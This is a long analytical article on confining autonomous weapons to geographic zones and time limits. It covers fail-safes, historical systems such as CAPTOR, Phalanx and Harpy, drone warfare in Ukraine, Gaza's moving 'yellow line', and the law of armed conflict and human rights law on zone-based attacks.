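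The British rules also require the flight to end immediately if the drone leaves its volume. At the stricter levels, no single failure may carry it beyond a surrounding buffer. One way to comply is to tether the drone, which limits where it can go even if its position estimate is wrong, much as a mooring cable holds a sea mine in place. A tether would be useless, however, for a weapon that has to search four square kilometres.

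Coming down removes most of the danger from a civil drone, but a weapon that comes down still has a warhead. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) excludes weapons and munitions from its risk method. Under its guidance, operators carrying dangerous goods may have to show that they can contain the goods too.

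### How the mission ends

The weapon needs a way to stop when its time is up, and a default for when it loses contact with its operator. Boulanin and colleagues include deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms among the controls that a weapon may need. Each of the obvious choices has a weakness:

| Behaviour | What it depends on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on until the time limit | A working clock | Nobody can call off an attack |
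| Return to base | A good position estimate | The weapon may fly the wrong way |
| Land and disarm | A working disarming mechanism | Explosive remains on the ground |
| Self-destruct in the air | A working self-destruct mechanism | Fragments fall on whoever is below |

The best response depends on what has failed. A weapon that has lost its radio link but can still determine its position can fly home. If it can't determine its position either, it might fly to the wrong place, so it would be better for it to disarm and come down, preferably while it is still likely to be over the zone.

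Civilians would be safest if the weapon stopped attacking as soon as it lost contact, whatever it did next. Armed forces have a serious objection, which is that an enemy could then stop the weapon's attack simply by cutting its radio link. They want autonomous weapons partly because enemies can cut these links.

A compromise would be a permission to attack that lapses unless the operator renews it. If the permission lasted ten minutes, a weapon that lost contact could keep attacking for at most ten minutes instead of the rest of the six hours. This would also limit how far the weapon could travel while still able to attack. At 30 metres per second, it could fly 18 kilometres in ten minutes, compared with 648 kilometres in six hours if its power lasted.

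A time limit needs neither a radio link nor a position estimate, so it can still work when the geofence has failed. The time limit has to disable the warhead as well as the software that looks for targets, or the weapon may become the same kind of hazard as a mine whose timer has failed.

### A boundary that civilians cannot see

A commander with a working radio link can change a software boundary in seconds, faster than soldiers could move two kilometres of fence. If a column of refugees approaches the north-east corner of the square, the commander can remove that corner from the zone or cancel the whole zone.

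But a geofence restricts only the weapon and, unlike a physical fence, does not stop or warn people. The farmer on the unwatched track could cross the line without knowing it, because the fields look the same on both sides.

Frequent changes could make this worse. A family following a leaflet that was correct at noon may walk into danger at two o'clock if the commander has since moved the line. One solution would be to let operators shrink a zone at once but enlarge it only after warning the people in the added area. The weapon would also have to confirm that it had received the smaller boundary, since otherwise it might keep using the old one.

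Phone alerts can reach many people quickly, as they did in the Baltic states. But those alerts told people to shelter from a drone that somebody had already noticed, and Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. An army that sets up its own zone knows where the boundary is and could warn people earlier, but it may not want to because the enemy would receive the same message. People near the front may also have no electricity or phone signal.

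An army could combine the two kinds of boundary by putting signs along the outer edge of the square and letting the weapon attack only beyond the 410-metre margin inside that edge. Somebody who walked past a sign would then have about five minutes to turn round before crossing the margin, but a driver at 15 metres per second would have less than half a minute. The army would also need to reach the edge of the zone to put up the signs, and it may want to use such a weapon where its soldiers cannot go.

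## Which autonomous weapons have already been confined to zones?

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that pick their own targets, and most of these weapons have worked inside a zone of some kind. Few needed a geofence, because if a weapon stands still, senses only a short distance or stays in the air for a few minutes, its user can set the zone by choosing where to place or aim it.

The table compares five types. Much of the detail comes from *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

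| Weapon | Who sets the zone | Size | Duration | Civilians kept out? | Human approves each shot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR sea mine | The navy that lays it | Up to about 7 km around each mine | Until a submarine passes or the power runs out | No, but it ignores surface ships | No |
| Phalanx gun | The crew | The area around one ship or base | While the crew leaves it on | No, but it fires only at fast objects on a collision course | Not usually, but the crew can stop it |
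| Sensor-fused munition | The gunner or aircrew | Less than several kilometres across | A very short flight | No | No, but a person has chosen the group of vehicles |
| Harpy loitering weapon | The operator, before launch | A broad area | Hours | No, but it attacks only radars | No |
| Sentry gun | Whoever installs it | Up to about 3 km from the gun | Indefinite | Sometimes, by fences and guards | Yes, in most reported use |

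### A mine that releases a torpedo

The US Navy's Mark 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was a mine that launched a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Military Periscope, an online weapons database, lists its components as a homing torpedo, a device for analysing threats, a library of acoustic signatures and an anchor. Aircraft or submarines laid the mines as a barrier across deep water. According to *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page by the VP-4 Association, a US naval veterans' group, the mine could classify passing submarines, and its detection system ignored surface craft and friendly submarines.

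The hobbyist wiki entry *Mark 60 CAPTOR*, on Fandom, gives a firing range of about 7.3 kilometres. If the torpedo could reach that far in every direction, one mine covered about 167 square kilometres, more than 40 times the area of the commander's square. A chart that marked only the mine's position would greatly understate the danger area.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) leaves ordinary mines out of its discussion of autonomous weapons because they are simple and stay in a known place. It makes an exception for mines like CAPTOR, which it describes as closer to loitering weapons. At the time, the United States had retired CAPTOR, while Russia and China had a similar mine, the PMK-2.

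The US Navy has since returned to the idea. Naval Today's *US Navy orders additional Hammerhead anti-submarine mine systems* (2026) reports a $230 million order for Hammerhead, a moored mine meant to detect, classify and engage submarines. Uncrewed underwater vehicles can lay it, and deliveries run until late 2028.

Hardly any civilians travel by submarine, so nobody has to keep them out of such a zone, and an autonomous weapon's errors are less likely to harm them in the deep sea than in most places. But the safety of merchant ships overhead depends on the classifier, since no person checks its output before the torpedo launches.

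### Guns that defend a ship or a base

Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Its zone surrounds the ship and moves with it. According to SIPRI, the control system checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a range of speeds that the crew can adjust.

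Few civilian objects pass all three tests. An airliner flying overhead is not on course to hit the ship, and a fishing boat is too slow. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a paper by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that Phalanx and the similar Goalkeeper have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons.

SIPRI also reports that the ship version of the gun can fire at fast attack boats as well as missiles, while the land version fires only at incoming projectiles in the air. The reason seems to be that the risk of hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders is higher on land.

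Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 states that had or were developing defences of this general kind, including longer-range missile systems. These defences target objects, not people, and their operators are close enough to physically disable them. This lets operators prevent further wrong shots, though they may be too slow to prevent the first.

A human operator can also cause the mistake, so human approval protects civilians only if the person approving the shot understands what the sensors show. On 3 July 1988, the American warship *USS Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook the airliner for a descending warplane and decided to fire.

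Some armoured vehicles carry smaller defences that shoot down incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles. These react in a fraction of a second, so nobody can approve each shot. One of them, the Israeli Trophy, reportedly shuts down on an uncrewed vehicle if the vehicle loses contact with its operator. This is a practical way to handle lost links, and it is easier to accept in a defensive weapon because shutting down leaves the vehicle unprotected but does not interrupt an attack.

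### Munitions that search where somebody aimed them

A sensor-fused munition opens above a group of vehicles and releases several smaller charges, each with a sensor for finding a vehicle to hit. Scharre and Horowitz describe a version dropped from aircraft. Gunners can also fire similar munitions in artillery shells, and they set the search area by choosing where to aim and where the shell opens.

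The munition's flight is too short for it to search several kilometres of countryside. If the crew fires it without knowing where the vehicles are, it will probably find nothing. Scharre and Horowitz therefore class it as semi-autonomous, since a person has chosen the group of vehicles even if the sensors determine which one each charge hits. The weapon's limited reach gives its users a military reason to find out what is in the zone before they fire.

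Longer-flying missiles weaken that incentive. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone can search for armoured vehicles in an area its operator has programmed. The operator first has to assess whether friendly forces or civilians are at risk there. The missile reportedly uses detailed radar images to reject buses, cars and buildings. When searching this way, it needs no human input after launch, so the operator's assessment has to remain correct until the missile strikes.

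### Loitering weapons that attack radars

The Israeli Harpy is one of the clearest examples of an autonomous weapon with a programmed zone. Before launch, the operator gives it coordinates or a route. It flies to the area, turns on a sensor that detects radar transmissions, and dives into a radar that matches its target profile. It may also follow rules about which radars to attack first.

Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars:

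| | Harpy | HARM |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 500 km | 90 km |
| Speed | 185 km/h | Over 1,200 km/h |
| Time in the air | At least 2.7 hours | About 4.5 minutes |
| What the user must know | The area to search | The particular radar to attack |

The Harpy can search for about 36 times as long as HARM, so the user can launch it without a particular target in mind. This does not require a more sophisticated sensor than HARM's. A later model, the Harpy NG, can circle for nine hours.

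A radar is a good target for such a weapon because its signal reveals its position, and few civilian devices transmit like an air-defence radar. But the Harpy's sensor cannot detect people near the antenna, and who is there may change during a nine-hour flight.

SIPRI found four loitering weapons in service that could complete an attack on their own, all Israeli. Three also had a mode in which a person supervised the attack, and users seemed to reserve full autonomy for attacks on air defences. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop's supervised mode when it struck six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers, in April 2016. The United States, Britain and Germany all cancelled their own fully autonomous models, partly because of controversy over machines selecting targets.

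### Sentry guns that waited for an operator

The evidence is weak for the popular claim that robot guns on the Korean border shoot intruders without human approval. News reports in 2010 said that South Korean machine-gun robots had begun duty in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip between North and South Korea. But SIPRI says that the 1953 armistice bars weapons from the zone and that neither of South Korea's two robot models has ever been fielded there.

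The older model, Samsung's SGR-A1, reportedly alerted an operator when it detected a person. The operator could then speak to the person through the gun's audio equipment and decide whether to fire. Scharre and Horowitz note that sources conflict and that, according to some, the gun also had a mode in which it could attack under human supervision. Having that mode would not show that anyone used it.

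The newer Super aEgis II provides better evidence, because its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to carry out an attack without an operator. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and fire manually. The company told the BBC that all its customers used that mode. This account is plausible, though DODAAM has an interest in reassuring the public. The gun can detect a human-sized target three kilometres away in daylight, but it cannot tell a civilian from a soldier.

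Supporters of fully autonomous sentry guns argue that this would not matter in the DMZ, because no civilians are there. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, a study of human rights limits on autonomous weapons, quotes a Samsung engineer: "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." But she points out that North Korean defectors have crossed the DMZ, and so has at least one South Korean civilian. Such crossings are rare, but a sentry gun should not fire on a defector.

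Israel's guns around Gaza were remote-controlled, although reports described a plan for "automated kill zones" 1,500 metres deep, with machine guns, ground sensors and drones linked in a network. SIPRI reports that the model it examined, Sentry Tech, could only alert an operator, who then decided whether to shoot.

Brehm gives an older example of the same confusion. The fence on the border between East and West Germany had mines set off by tripwires. Official references to these as "automatic" firing devices led people to believe that robot guns guarded the border.

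### The drone strip in Ukraine

In 2023, Russian minefields helped stop a Ukrainian offensive in the south. Sauer reports that soldiers had stacked several anti-tank mines in some places. By 2025, small drones were also doing much to block advances. Both armies watched the ground on either side of the front, which soldiers call the kill zone, so closely that a vehicle moving in the open was likely to be attacked.

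The strip's outer edge depends on how far the drones can fly and keep contact with their pilots, not on a line drawn by a commander. Early in 2025, accounts from the front commonly put the depth at 10 to 15 kilometres on each side. By the end of the year, many gave 20 kilometres or more. One reason was the spread of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam. A village could therefore end up inside the strip even if the front line had not moved.

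In most of these attacks, a pilot picked the target from a video feed. On some models, the pilot marks a vehicle and software then guides the drone to it over the last few hundred metres, even if jamming has cut the link. These models are not autonomous weapon systems, because the pilot still chooses the target.

The Russian V2U drone may go further. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that it could search for and select targets by itself. Examining captured drones can reveal what they can do, but it is harder to establish how often Russian crews let the software choose targets.

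Drone crews also set ambushes that resemble minefields. They land an armed drone beside a road and leave it there with its motors off. When the camera shows a vehicle approaching, the pilot launches the drone and attacks. Unlike with a mine, a person decides whether to strike, and the drone can wait only as long as its battery lasts. If the battery runs out before a vehicle comes, live explosive remains at the roadside. A drone that detonated by itself when somebody came near would work just like a mine.

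Civilians who remain in the strip are still not safe, even though pilots control the drones. United Nations human rights monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon. Most of these drones carried cameras, so poor target recognition by machines cannot explain all of the casualties.

### Gaza's moving line

In Israel's restricted areas in Gaza, soldiers on the ground or operators of remote-controlled weapons controlled the fire. The areas show how well an armed force keeps the boundary of a declared zone fixed and visible when civilians live beside it, but they are not evidence about autonomous targeting.

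For years, farmers in Gaza had no clear way to tell how close to the border fence they could safely go. Brehm wrote in 2017 that the edges of the no-go areas inside Gaza were neither clearly marked nor fenced. She cites a Palestinian human rights group that reported attacks on people up to about 1.5 kilometres from the border fence.

Under the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli forces withdrew behind a new boundary, the "yellow line". On 17 October, Israeli fire killed 11 members of one family in a vehicle in Gaza City, according to the territory's civil defence service. The army said the vehicle had crossed the line. Soldiers began marking the line with yellow concrete blocks a few days later.

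The blocks made the boundary visible, but the boundary moved. In July, *Gazans uprooted as Israel expands ‘yellow line’ military zone* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported accounts from residents and Hamas officials that Israel had moved the blocks forward and displaced more people. *Gaza ethnic cleansing concerns rise with expanding Israeli occupation* (deHahn, 2026) reported that the UN human rights office, after two weeks of research in October, also found that Israeli control had expanded, from 53% of Gaza at the ceasefire to 70%. The area outside the line therefore shrank by more than a third, from 47% of Gaza to 30%.

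Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel’s Yellow Line, a Shifting Edge of War Pushing Gazans from Home* (2026) describes a resident, Assem Dawla, loading mattresses onto a truck in Gaza City near the yellow blocks. He said that evacuation orders and the advancing line had forced his family to leave a shelter for the seventh or eighth time since the war began. His account suggests that someone can know exactly what the blocks mean and still be unable to plan around them, though it cannot show how well residents in general understand the boundary.

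The changes may also last. On 15 November 2026, Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported in *İsrail, Gazze'de "Sarı Hat" yakınındaki evleri bombalayarak aileleri yeniden göçe zorluyor* that Israeli forces were moving the blocks deeper into Gaza and demolishing buildings to make the new boundary permanent. Three days later, Prager (2026) reported in *Thousands of Palestinians Flee Israel’s New Assault Past Gaza’s “Yellow Line”* that Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, wanted the areas to become permanent parts of the country's security zones.

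An army that enforces a line with guns or drones can move the line whenever it chooses. A promise to attack only inside a zone protects civilians much less if the weapon's owner can enlarge the zone without anyone else's agreement.

### What the safest cases have in common

The case for safety is strongest for ship defences such as Phalanx. The crew turns them on when it expects a threat, and an operator is on board. They fire at missiles, not people, and few civilians come near. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a paper by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for new law on these weapons, describes earlier systems similarly, as mostly defensive and often stationary, with an operator alongside and a fixed target profile.

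The other weapons lack at least one of these features and depend more on the rest. CAPTOR had no operator and could wait a long time, so it needed a place with almost no civilians. The Harpy flies for hours without human control, which is easier to defend when its only targets are radars. Sentry guns watch for people, and customers insisted on approving each shot. In the Ukrainian strip, pilots usually decide whether to strike, but the danger has lasted for years in places where people still live.

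These comparisons can't show how much each feature contributes, because armed forces seldom publish how often such weapons fire or what they hit by mistake. Some of the weapons have also seen little combat, so a clean record may mean only that they have had few chances to go wrong.

The weapon in the commander's square would have two of the four features, since it attacks vehicles and runs for six hours. But six hours is far longer than the flight of a sensor-fused munition, and civilians drive vehicles too. The weapon's safety would depend largely on whether the square was nearly empty of civilians and whether an operator could see enough to stop a bad attack.

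## Does a boundary make the attacks inside it lawful?

The commander's legal case for using the weapon in the square depends on knowing what is inside. If only enemy forces are there, and nobody else arrives before the weapon strikes, an attack by even a crude weapon may be lawful. But the boundary doesn't change anyone's legal status, so a farmer who crosses it is still a civilian.

### Judging the area instead of the target

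In 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because it expected them to be unable to tell soldiers from civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), both lawyers at the US Naval War College, replied in *Out of the Loop* that a weapon needs this ability only where there are civilians. They argued that a machine with no such ability might lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote part of the desert, because it would find only military targets there.

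They compared such a machine to the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The missiles were too inaccurate to reliably hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful. But Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert.

Article 36's *Autonomous weapons*, an essay based on remarks by the group's Richard Moyes, gives a smaller example. A commander knows for certain that everyone in a building is an enemy combatant, and sends in a machine that attacks human shapes, but only inside the building and only for a short time. Moyes opposes autonomous weapons and fears that the permitted zones would grow, but he concedes that it would be hard to call this a direct breach of existing law. He expects supporters to add that the machine would save soldiers from having to storm the building, and perhaps spare neighbours whom a bomb might kill.

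In both examples, a person still makes the legal judgement, but earlier and about a place. The weapon only has to stay there and stop on time. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from lawful targets therefore legally needs a boundary. Its users must be able to restrict where it operates and arguably for how long, since few areas are always free of civilians. If jamming defeats the geofence, it removes both the physical protection for civilians and the legal basis for the attack.

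The reasoning is sound for the desert and the building, but commanders will rarely know as much as these examples assume. Where a few civilians may be present, the rule of precautions also limits the choice of weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher say that a force may not use an autonomous weapon if another available weapon would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians and no significant extra risk to its operators. The ICRC agrees that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a force from taking feasible precautions, such as giving a warning that a slower weapon would have allowed.

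### Rules that apply inside the line

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main written rules on attacks. The United States has not joined it but accepts most of these rules as customary law.

If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to presume that they are. Article 52 and the mine rules create a similar presumption for normally civilian objects. A zone in which a weapon attacks every human shape reverses the presumption about people, because being there makes a person a target. A commander can justify this only with evidence strong enough to remove the doubt beforehand. Watching every door of a building for two days may provide that evidence, but ordering everyone to leave does not.

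Schmitt and Thurnher point out that a slight doubt does not trigger the presumption. They think the test is whether a reasonable attacker would hesitate, and they would tolerate more doubt in an intense battle than in a quiet area. They suggest giving the machine a doubt threshold that its user can adjust. A person small enough to be a child would then count heavily against an attack. A weapon that could do this well would depend less on its boundary. But the machine could assess doubt only from what its sensors detect, and a truck carrying a family may match a target profile perfectly.

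Article 51 (reprinted in Crimes of War's *Art 51*) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. The ICRC applies this ban to a weapon set to attack one type of troop carrier. Activating the weapon would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to set it off, or did not know what else might set it off.

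Like the mine rules, Article 51 forbids attackers from treating clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target. A weapon that attacked everything between a headquarters at one end and an ammunition store at the other would plainly break this rule. It is less clear how the rule applies to a weapon that searches the whole town but fires only at armoured vehicles.

In a SIPRI study, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) describe two possible readings of how the law of armed conflict limits autonomous weapons. The stricter reading bars a weapon from attacking separate targets in one mission without further authorisation or guidance from its user. The looser reading allows this if the targets belong to a larger, coherent military objective. The looser reading needs some limit, because almost any two enemy vehicles belong to the same army and could be counted as part of one objective.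 A commander could avoid much of the problem by drawing a small zone around each target and leaving out the streets in between.

### Declaring a zone does not empty it

Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and staying at home after a warning is not taking a direct part. Some people will be too ill to leave, and others will never have seen the warning. Attackers must give an effective warning when circumstances permit, but doing so does not release them from their other duties.

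During the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese forces designated "free-fire zones", where troops could fire without asking for clearance each time. Civilians were supposed to have left, but many stayed or came back, and some soldiers treated everyone they found there as an enemy. An army may lawfully simplify its clearance procedure for a zone, but it may not presume that everyone inside is hostile, even if it has repeatedly warned civilians to leave.

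Navies sometimes declare exclusion zones at sea and warn ships to stay out. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by a group of experts, says that a navy cannot escape its legal duties by declaring such a zone, and that the same law applies inside and outside it. During the Falklands War, for example, a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* on 2 May 1982, outside the exclusion zone that Britain had declared around the islands. The sinking remains politically controversial, but under the law of naval warfare the cruiser was a military objective wherever it was, because it was an enemy warship. A hospital ship would likewise have kept its protection inside the zone.

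A declared zone can also mislead the people enforcing it. In 1994, American fighter pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq flew past two US Army helicopters for a close look, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. Schmitt and Thurnher rightly cite the case to show that human judgement can fail too. The pilots also expected any unfamiliar helicopter in the zone to be hostile, and an autonomous weapon's user could build the same expectation into its target profile.

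### Can the land itself be a target?

An object can be a military objective because of where it is. The ICRC includes a hill among its examples of objects that may become military objectives. Britain and several other states declared when they joined Additional Protocol I that an area of land can qualify. On this view, an army that shells an empty mountain pass to keep the enemy out is attacking the pass itself.

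According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, some states go further and would presume that any person or object in a defined area of heavy fighting, sometimes called a "kill box", is a legitimate target. Other states and some campaign groups reply that location alone cannot show who is a combatant, and the presumption of civilian status supports their view.

The narrower view is easier to defend but helps the commander little. The land must still meet the usual test for a military objective at the time of the attack. A pass that enemy tanks need tomorrow may meet this test, but may no longer do so once they take another road. Four square kilometres of ordinary farmland probably would not meet it. Even where the land qualifies, a bus driving across it does not become part of the land. An attacker shelling the pass would have to count expected harm to the passengers as civilian harm, and a weapon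 that selected the bus as its target would be attacking the bus rather than the land.

### Soldiers who stop fighting

Even a perfect fence around an area with no civilians would not make every attack inside it lawful. The law also protects fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, and fighters come under this protection inside the zone, often because of the attack itself.

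Suppose the machine in Moyes's building shoots one man, who lies on the floor still moving, and a second man then drops his rifle and raises his hands. The commander was right that everyone inside was an enemy combatant, but attacking either man is now unlawful, and a machine that targets human shapes could still attack both.

The ICRC doubts that a machine could reliably recognise such changes. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A sensor may be unable to distinguish a soldier putting down a weapon and raising his hands from one about to shoulder it and fire. A shorter time limit helps little, because a person's status can change within seconds. The ICRC adds that using such weapons in large numbers could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

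One reasonable reply is that an artillery crew ten kilometres away cannot see a surrender either, yet artillery is lawful. Schmitt and Thurnher make a similar point about missiles that pilots fire at aircraft beyond visual range. Article 41 of the protocol protects people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. A gunner whose shell lands just after a man raises his hands has probably not broken this rule.

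The comparison with artillery is weaker for a machine that enters a room and selects one person to attack. If that person raised their hands in surrender, a soldier in the doorway would see it and have to hold fire. An army that sends a machine instead should not be able to excuse the killing by saying that the machine could not recognize the surrender.

Weapons that attack only vehicles reduce this problem but do not remove it. Many armies use an ambulance version of their armoured troop carriers, and the law protects it while it is doing medical work. A weapon that identifies vehicles by their outline and engine heat might not detect the red cross on the ambulance's side, so the commander's square could contain an unlawful target even with no civilians in it.

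### How long the commander's knowledge lasts

Suppose a patrol finds the square empty at noon. From then on, civilians enter at an average rate of *r* per hour, with the rate staying constant and each entry independent of the others. In a very short interval *dt*, the chance that nobody enters is 1 − *r dt*. Multiplying these chances together over *T* hours gives exp(−*rT*), so the chance of at least one entry is:

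*P* = 1 − exp(−*rT*)

The table uses *r* = 0.02, or one entry every 50 hours on average. The last column assumes that the weapon wrongly attacks one entrant in ten, which reduces the effective rate to 0.002 per hour.

| Time since the patrol | Chance of at least one entry | Chance of at least one wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 hours | 11% | 1.2% |
| 24 hours | 38% | 4.7% |
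| 7 days | 97% | 29% |
| 30 days | Nearly 100% | 76% |

The result depends heavily on *r*, and the value used here is only an illustration. In the Falklands, where there was about one known entry per minefield every 60 years, the chance of an entry in 30 days would be roughly 0.1%. Near a busy road, an entry could be almost certain within an hour.

People are more likely to enter a larger zone. If they cross each kilometre of the edge equally often, a square ten kilometres on each side has five times as many entries as the commander's, and the chance of an entry in six hours rises from 11% to 45%. Armed forces that enlarge a zone to allow for navigation errors would be accepting this higher chance of entry.

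The rate can also change suddenly. If a road reopens after three hours and civilians then arrive once every two hours on average, the chance of at least one arrival during the six hours is 79%. People also travel in groups, so a single arrival may be a whole family. The formula leaves out the risk that the patrol missed somebody in a cellar at noon.

No treaty sets a maximum acceptable chance that a civilian will enter the zone. The rule of proportionality tolerates some expected harm to civilians, so an 11% chance does not by itself make it unlawful to switch on the weapon. But in the ICRC's troop-carrier example, using the weapon becomes unlawful once the user could reasonably expect civilians to trigger a strike, and lawyers could disagree about whether 11%, 38% or 79% reaches that point. A commander who had these figures and left the weapon on for 30 days could hardly claim that a civilian's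 arrival was unexpected.

Checking the square by drone every hour could limit how long people stayed there unnoticed, though it would not reduce the number who entered. The checks would help them only if the operator could suspend the weapon.

The military value of a strike also changes. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a commander could program in a maximum level of civilian harm for each kind of target. They consider a limit of one civilian per enemy tank generally reasonable during intense fighting. But they acknowledge that a tank firing on friendly troops is worth more than one far behind the front, and that destroying a command post matters less once the enemy is close to defeat. A limit that was defensible when it was set may therefore become too high, even if no civilian has moved.

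### One attack or many?

Suppose a weapon carries eight missiles and waits in a zone for ten days. If the whole deployment counts as one attack, the commander might try to justify killing a family on the ninth day by citing the air-defence battery the weapon destroyed on the first. If each strike counts as a separate attack, the commander must justify the ninth day's strike by what that strike was expected to achieve.

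Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins, and Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac add that its end is unclear too. It might end when the weapon switches off, runs out of ammunition or stops searching. If the operator changes the target profile partway through, that may start a new attack that needs a new legal assessment, but resuming a suspended attack may not. The United States told other governments in 2019 that firing a weapon once might be only part of an attack, and that activating a weapon might not be an attack.

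The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, but considers every attack to begin when the weapon is activated. Attacks on days one and nine would therefore begin at the same moment. Counting from activation has a practical purpose, because it may be the last time a person can judge any of the attacks.

It allows the commander to group some strikes when calculating military advantage. If several loitering weapons attack radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system, the commander may consider each strike's contribution to that operation. Unrelated strikes need separate justifications, and even a combined attack must be a finite event with defined limits. This approach is better for a weapon that waits, because otherwise the commander could make almost any strike look proportionate by leaving the weapon on for longer.

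Brehm shows that defining an attack too narrowly or too broadly causes problems. If a new attack began whenever the machine detected someone, people would have to control each use of force so closely that autonomous weapons would have little or no use. If one attack could cover a wide area for a long time, the rules would lose much of their effect. She concludes that people must limit every attack in space and time tightly enough that they can notice changes and respond.

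### Who answers for an outdated judgement?

Commanders are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them when they decide, not on what happens afterwards. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker reasonably expects a strike to kill five civilians, but it unpredictably kills 15. The strike does not breach proportionality as long as five deaths would not have been excessive.

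This could leave nobody accountable for a death caused by a weapon that waits for its target. Suppose one commander activates the weapon on Monday, after careful reconnaissance, and hands over command to another on Wednesday. Families start returning home on Thursday, and the weapon kills some of them on Friday. The first commander may have acted reasonably, and the second never ordered the attack.

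Several rules narrow this gap. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last programmed it, partly because local patterns of movement change. The first commander should therefore have foreseen on Monday that the information would be out of date by Friday. Once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful, the second commander must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it. If reports of returning families had arrived on Thursday and the weapon could be switched off, leaving it on would be hard to defend.

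Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report that some states think the duty to cancel means somebody must always be able to intervene. Others reply that this could outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. That objection is much weaker for a weapon that waits for days, because civilians have more time to enter the area. A missile like HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, and at the rate in the table, the chance of a civilian entering the area in that time is only 0.15%.

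Even so, a court may find no individual guilty. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and a commander who relied on old information may have been careless without intending to hit anyone protected. The state may still be responsible. A permission to attack that expires unless renewed is already useful when a radio link fails. It would also help here if each new commander had to renew it.

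### When policing rules apply

Away from the fighting, the rules are stricter. Human rights law allows the authorities to use lethal force only when absolutely necessary, usually because a particular person poses an imminent threat to life. Brehm argues that these rules govern a sentry gun on a peacetime border. If the gun shot somebody by itself, this could not start a war, so the looser rules of armed conflict would still not apply.

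East Germany used mines to stop its citizens from leaving. About two and a half million people had fled to the West between 1949 and 1961, when East Germany built the Berlin Wall. A former head of the border troops later told the UN Human Rights Committee that the mines had been only in military exclusion zones, behind high fences and warning signs, and that people knew of the danger. Brehm notes that this closely resembles the argument for autonomous sentries. In 2001, in a case brought by other former officials, the European Court of Human Rights held that the border policy flagrantly infringed the right to life, despite the fences and signs. But the state was trapping its own population, so the judgment is less useful as a guide to guarding, say, an ammunition store.

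Two cases about Turkish army minefields are closer to that situation, and their results differ. In the first, summarised in Harvard Law School's *Anti-Personnel Mines Case Decided by ECtHR* (2006), a mine wounded nine-year-old Erkan Erol and other children who had gone to gather their sheep on former grazing land. According to Brehm, the area had a fence and warning signs, and the villagers knew about the mines. The European Court accepted that the army had laid the mines to protect its post, but found the safety measures "clearly insufficient" and held that Turkey had violated the right to life.

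In the second case, a mine injured a 12-year-old shepherd, Erkan Sarıhan, in a field surrounded by barbed wire 150 metres from his village. This time the Court found no violation, though two of the seven judges dissented. Strasbourg Observers' *Trivializing anti-personnel mines and ignoring childness* (2017), a critical commentary on the judgment, quotes the majority's view that complete protection was impossible because human behaviour is unpredictable. The first case is the safer guide for a state that plans to rely on a fence, because it is easy to predict that children following sheep will enter a field beside a village.

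In Brehm's view, a sentry gun that could reliably tell villagers from intruders would still not satisfy human rights law, because intruders have a right to life too. She cites cases from the Cyprus buffer zone, which indicate that the authorities must assess each time whether lethal force is necessary, even if the person has ignored a warning, is suspected of carrying a weapon or is wearing an enemy uniform. Replacing guards with a machine also removes one of the main reasons for shooting, since no guard's life is in danger.

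Some of these limits still apply during a war. In a prisoner-of-war camp, for example, guards may not automatically open fire on a prisoner who crosses the camp's "death line". Some lawyers also think that an army must follow policing rules more often as its control over an area grows. This would be a problem for the commander's square, because soldiers who can stop every car at a roadblock may also be able to arrest the driver. But most experts at a 2012 ICRC meeting did not regard control over an area as decisive. Many of them gave the most weight to the targeted person's status, function or conduct. On that view, an enemy soldier driving a troop carrier through the square would probably remain a lawful target.

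## What limits on area and time do current rules and proposals set for autonomous weapons?

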